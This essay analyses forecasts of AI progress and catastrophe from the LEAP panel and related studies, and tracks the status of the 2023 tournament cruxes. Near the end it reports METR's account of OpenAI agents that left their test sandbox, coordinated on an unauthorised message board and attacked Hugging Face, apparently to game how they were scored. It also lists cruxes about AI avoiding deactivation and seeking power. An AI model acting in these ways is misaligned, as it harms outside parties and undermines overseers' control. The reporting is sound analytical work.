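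The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the panel's questions. Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of rapid change, is a co-author of the paper.

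LEAP is a series of surveys with no organised debate between camps, but the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the results, so members can learn what their colleagues think. A member who answered in the summer of 2025 could read the panel's forecasts that November and answer a repeated question differently the following spring. Some of the movement between surveys could therefore reflect the kind of conformity that researchers have found in Delphi panels.

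For many questions, members give a range as well as a central forecast, which makes it possible to separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert thinks AI will assist with 10% of American work hours in 2030 and another thinks 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance within each forecast is 25 (5 squared). The variance between the two central forecasts is also 25, since each is 5 points from their average of 15. Disagreement and individual uncertainty then each account for half of the total variance.

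The real panel closely matches this example. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variance to disagreement between experts and 49% to uncertainty within their individual forecasts. Even a process that got every expert to agree on a central forecast would therefore leave about half of the variance and reduce the overall standard deviation by only about 30%.

Experts disagreed much more within professions than between them. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts as groups, so a committee with both an economist and a computer scientist may not include opposing views.

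#### The same question nine months later

In its first survey, LEAP asked its members how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each member assigned probabilities to the levels, which together give an expected level for that member.

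LEAP repeated the question in April and May 2026. These are the average expected levels for people who answered both times, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap between them | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
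| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved. In the 2022 tournament, the experts had changed their forecasts more than the superforecasters, who moved slightly away from them. This time both groups moved in the same direction, and the superforecasters moved about twice as far. The most common choice among superforecasters rose from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century.

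Dropouts can't explain the result, because the comparison includes only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The most likely cause is the visible progress of AI. When the second survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a person about an hour and a half, by METR's measure. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR tested Anthropic's Mythos model and measured just over three hours.

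Individual answers shifted less uniformly than the averages suggest. After the same nine months of news, about three quarters of participants were within one level of their first answer, while 15% had risen by more than a level, expecting much more of AI, and 11% had fallen by more than a level, expecting much less. The halving also depends on treating the steps of the scale as equal, but the step from credit cards to electricity may differ in size from the step from electricity to agriculture.

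Silver's scale measures the size of AI's impact, so an AI that cured most diseases and one that killed a tenth of humanity would both rank high on it. The superforecasters had come to expect AI to have a larger impact, but they may not have become more worried about it. In the same survey, about 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

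On some questions, superforecasters now expected faster progress than experts did. Superforecasters thought AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and experts by 2030. If AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In 2022, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts. The definitions and panels differ from those in 2022, so this does not prove that the same people reversed their positions, but superforecasters can no longer be described as the group that expects slower progress.

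Similar forecasts can also rest on incompatible reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some members attributed high company valuations and data centre construction to a bubble. Others thought better AI agents would let companies increase revenue without hiring more people. If investment collapsed, the two groups would probably revise their forecasts very differently.

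Most of LEAP's experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, as most experts had in the 2022 tournament. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems of which six were open. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI in November 2026, settled the question. The median expert also expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but the UN panel reported a leading score of 88% in 2026.

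### Catastrophe in a slow world and a fast one

In May and June 2026 LEAP asked about AI catastrophe, on the same scale as in the 2022 tournament. Experts answered once assuming slow progress in AI by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

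| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

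The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 12% for a catastrophe by 2100, without assuming any particular speed of progress. Someone who answers 2% for slow progress and 10% for fast progress must have an overall estimate between the two, provided that their answer for moderate progress also lies in between. That is lower than 12%, but the two medians come from different people, so the difference can't show that anybody changed their mind. Only 32 AI experts took part in 2022, and many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism. LEAP's 339 experts include economists and policy researchers, many of whom might have given low figures in 2022 as well.

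The comparison with superforecasters is less complete because the written results from 2026 give only experts' figures for an AI catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2.13% in 2022. In the 2026 results, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave it 62% and the public 35%. This suggests that superforecasters don't regard AI as harmless, but someone can expect AI to cause a deadly power grid failure and still think it nearly impossible for AI to kill 800 million people.

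The median expert's answers for 2100 differ fivefold depending on the speed of AI progress, nearly as much as experts and superforecasters differed in 2022. In principle, then, two people who disagreed only about that speed could differ nearly as much as those two groups did. The hundredfold gap of 2023 is too large to explain this way unless people also disagreed about how dangerous fast progress would be.

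#### A more worried group

People who work on the largest risks give much higher figures. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

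That median isn't directly comparable to LEAP's 10%. The question was not limited to AI, and people can lose control of their future without anyone dying. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, adding that it might not make the future bad. A catastrophe could also kill a tenth of humanity and leave the survivors in control. Most respondents had already decided that these risks were worth devoting their careers to, and the results include only those who agreed to share their answers.

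The 25% equals the concerned participants' median at the start of the 2023 study. Different people were answering a broader question, so the match can't show that views stayed the same. But it gives no sign that three years of public argument brought the most worried people in the field closer to the sceptics.

These respondents expected AGI far sooner than LEAP's experts did, with a median date of 2033, even though their definition also covered physical jobs, which LEAP's left out. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give somewhat higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in those estimates (0.25 squared).

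### Do experts disagree about AI, or about what it will do?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate these two kinds of disagreement. It surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. It asked them to forecast economic growth, employment and inequality, then to make the same forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. It also asked how likely each scenario was.

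An invented example with two scenarios shows what the extra questions add:

| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Annual growth if rapid | Annual growth if not | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 4% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Boris | 20% | 4% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Clara | 60% | 2.5% | 2% | 2.3% |

Boris and Clara have nearly the same overall forecast, but they disagree with Ana for different reasons. If new test results persuaded Boris that rapid progress was 60% likely, he would forecast 3.2% growth, the same as Ana. Clara already agrees with Ana about AI's progress, so bringing their forecasts together would require evidence about how capable AI affects an economy.

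With many respondents, a variance decomposition serves the same purpose by estimating how much of the spread in forecasts comes from different beliefs about progress and how much from different beliefs about the effects of a given amount of progress. Karger and colleagues found that the spread came mainly from disagreement about the effects of highly capable AI. They contrast this with Cunningham's (2025) argument that people are divided mainly over the pace of AI progress. As in LEAP, disagreement was much greater within groups than between them.

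The economists' overall forecasts were close together, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario varied much more. In that scenario, they expected annual growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. These changes are large but have precedents. Growth was faster after the Second World War, and a smaller share of adults was in the labour force before women entered it in large numbers.

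Because of this pattern, shared news can widen the gap between experts' forecasts. Suppose Ana and Clara had both started out thinking rapid progress only 15% likely. Their forecasts would have been 2.3% and about 2.1%, and they would have seemed to agree. If both then raised the chance of rapid progress to 60% after news of impressive new models, their forecasts would become 3.2% and 2.3%. The gap would quadruple even though they drew the same conclusion from the same news, because both would now think the scenario they disagree about is more likely.

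The result covers only growth and employment, and people may disagree about catastrophe for other reasons. But it fits the 2022 tournament, and the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument also disagreed with him mainly about what would happen once powerful AI existed. If experts disagree about catastrophe for the same reason, faster progress will not necessarily narrow their disagreement, even if they all recognise that progress is faster.

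#### The disputed 23%

Applying this method to catastrophe would require each expert's own probability of rapid progress and their estimate of the risk in each scenario. LEAP asked its experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported from the answers that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of the slow one, but critics soon pointed out that the question had not asked for those probabilities.

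Forecasting what share of a panel will call progress rapid is different from estimating the probability of rapid progress. Suppose one member sees a 20% chance that progress will be so dramatic that the whole panel calls it rapid, and an 80% chance that nobody does. Another is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that a fifth of the panel will call it rapid. Both can answer 20%, although only the first thinks unmistakably rapid progress is possible.

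The critics also objected that the original report had left out the words "best matching". Members had only three options, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described still had to choose it. One critic thought the slow scenario was very ambitious, because in it AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. One of the survey's designers replied that some members thought AI had already reached that level.

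The same designer defended asking people to predict the panel's verdict. There is no objective test of how rapid progress has been, so forecasts can be scored against a later vote, much as reciprocal scoring did in the 2022 tournament. This justifies the question, but the institute's first wording of the result was wrong. The institute had corrected it by early December 2025, and the report now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to call progress rapid.

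The correction also affects what a repeated survey could show. If the figure rose from 23% to 35%, members might expect faster progress, or they might only think their colleagues would rate the same progress more highly.

### What became of the 2023 cruxes

In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants named events that might change their minds if they happened by 2030. By December 2026, one of these had clearly happened, several had nearly or partly happened, and most were still open. The table gives each group's median probabilities for some of these events, taken from Rosenberg and colleagues.

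| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Met |
| AI can reliably write 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | Close, but hard to judge |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Close; the test is set for 2030 |
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 1% | Partly met at most |
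| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | First half arguably met |
| The United States requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | No sign of it |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research for at least six months | 5% | 3% | No sign of it |

The mathematical list included the Riemann hypothesis, so the November 2026 proof meets the condition, although under the rules a panel at Open Philanthropy makes the formal decision. The sceptics had thought such a success twice as likely as the concerned participants had, which shows that people can doubt that AI is dangerous without doubting its abilities.

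Neither group expected such a success to change its view of the risk much. The median sceptic's forecast of existential catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned participants' medians were 20% and about 24%, so success would, if anything, have made them slightly less worried. If the participants judged themselves correctly, AI's success did almost nothing to settle their disagreement. On the study's measure, it should have left a typical pair disagreeing slightly more than before.

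#### Near misses on the best crux

The crux expected to reduce disagreement most was what testers such as METR would find. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (August 2026) examined a closely related subject, an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

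This is evidence that AI agents can evade restrictions and act together outside a test environment, but it does not show that they can copy themselves and resist deactivation, both of which the crux requires. METR also thought that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. A concerned reader could accept METR's account and take the incident as a sign that AI systems pursue aims their developers never intended, while a sceptic could accept the same account and see badly supervised software trying to get a high mark.

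The crux about disabling a system has a similar problem. Its definition of power-seeking includes hacking on the AI's own initiative, and the agents attacked a target outside their test. But they were taking a hacking test, so a strict judge might not count the attack as their own initiative. The crux also requires that OpenAI tried to disable or destroy the system, and it is unclear whether ending a test or tightening its security would count.

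The forecasting crux has the opposite difficulty, because AI may be good enough at forecasting before the official test takes place. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the spring of 2025.

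The concerned participants look too optimistic about regulation so far. The American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, but did so after their release and without introducing a testing requirement. In November, according to Bloomberg, President Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

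#### Did anyone move as predicted?

Rosenberg and colleagues' published forecasts end in May 2023, so they can't show how the 22 participants reacted to any of this. To find out, someone would have to ask the same people the same question about existential catastrophe again and compare their answers with the reactions they had predicted. The new answers would also reflect other events since 2023, so a change after the Riemann proof would not show that the proof caused it.

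LEAP's results bear indirectly on the sceptics' most valuable crux, which was whether the tournament's superforecasters would become much more worried by 2030. The superforecasters on LEAP have raised their expectations of AI's impact without any organised attempt to persuade them. But the crux is about extinction, and the same superforecasters' estimates of that risk could have stayed near 0.38%. LEAP also asked its questions about catastrophe before the Hugging Face attack and the Riemann proof, so its 2026 figures can't show how either event affected anyone's estimate of the risk.
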